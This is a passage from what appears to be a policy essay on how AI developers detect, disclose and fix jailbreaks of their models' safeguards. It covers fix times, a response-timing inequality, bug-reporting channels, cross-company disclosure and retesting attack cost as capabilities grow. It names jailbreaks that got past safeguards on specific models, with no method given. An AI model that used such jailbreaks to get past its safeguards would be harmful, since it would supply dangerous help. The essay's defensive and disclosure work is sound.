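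Those 19 days are a poor estimate of how long a fix usually takes. They include talks with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, since it couldn't offer the model to anyone until the talks ended. A company whose model stayed on sale might take longer.

Companies disagree with outside researchers about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The speed of a fix probably depends on the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets graders raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch.

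A developer can restrict access while it works on a fix. CNAS's list of responses ranges from patching one jailbreak, through broader changes to safeguards and identity checks, to ending public access entirely. Anthropic can also widen its safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests but may stop an attack before anyone fully understands it.

The right response depends on how much time the attacker needs:

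**Time to notice + time to decide + time to fix or restrict < time the attacker needs**

If a developer takes five days to notice a jailbreak, two to decide what to do and 19 to fix it, the full response takes 26 days. That is fast enough to stop an attack that takes three months. To stop one that takes ten days, the developer would have to restrict access on the seventh day and finish the fix later. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release, which should shorten the time to decide.

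### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

Outsiders who find a jailbreak can alert the developer much sooner than it would otherwise notice, but only if they have somewhere to report it. In August 2026, a researcher outside the existing bounty programmes had no safe, direct way to report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons. Posting it publicly would give attackers the method before the developer could fix it.

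Google DeepMind relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button that sends no acknowledgement and a legal form that comes with no commitment to act. Neither lets users describe the method they used to get a harmful answer. Well-connected organisations have difficulties too. Gleave's group, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, but he and Barton-Cooper write that companies dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

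The law can discourage researchers from looking for dangers in a model and companies from recording them. A researcher who seeks harmful answers breaks the developer's usage rules and may have no legal protection. A company that records a danger may create evidence for people who later sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to ignore reports, although they don't show that any company has done so for that reason.

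A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their weapons bounties don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other companies. One company could fix the weakness while attackers kept using it on other companies' models, or saved it for a rival's next model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members actually share.

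Software companies have a better system. Since 1988 an organisation called CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories. Researchers traditionally agreed to stay silent only for a few months, while companies made the fix.

AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies don't have to cooperate with it.

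CNAS would give the US government a larger role. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when disclosure is safe. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Government testers could help settle disputes like the one between officials and Anthropic over how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. But some researchers, especially those outside the United States, may be reluctant to give a powerful jailbreak to an intelligence agency, so an independent organisation might receive more reports.

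### When to test again

A released model's abilities change little unless people find better ways to use it, but each new model can make the same jailbreak more valuable. At METR's doubling time, capability doubles more than three times in a year. Under the essay's assumption of steady growth, a model's help would be worth about 4.3 times as much after that year. If an attack cost of $14,200 were just enough to deter an attacker today, deterring the same attacker a year later would take about $61,500.

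Yearly testing would therefore be too infrequent. Developers should measure attack cost before each more capable release, and again when they give a model new tools or when someone discovers a new type of attack. They should also retest after changing their safeguards, even if the change is meant to help honest users. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, the tests of the June version did not measure how well the new rules resisted attack.

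Each retest should include every jailbreak the developer already knows about. Rerunning old attacks takes little effort, and would have caught the one that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People with skills and tools at least as good as a likely attacker's should also do a new search for jailbreaks. If they find that a new model gives much more dangerous help but costs no more to break than the last one, the developer should limit that help to vetted users until the model's safeguards improve.
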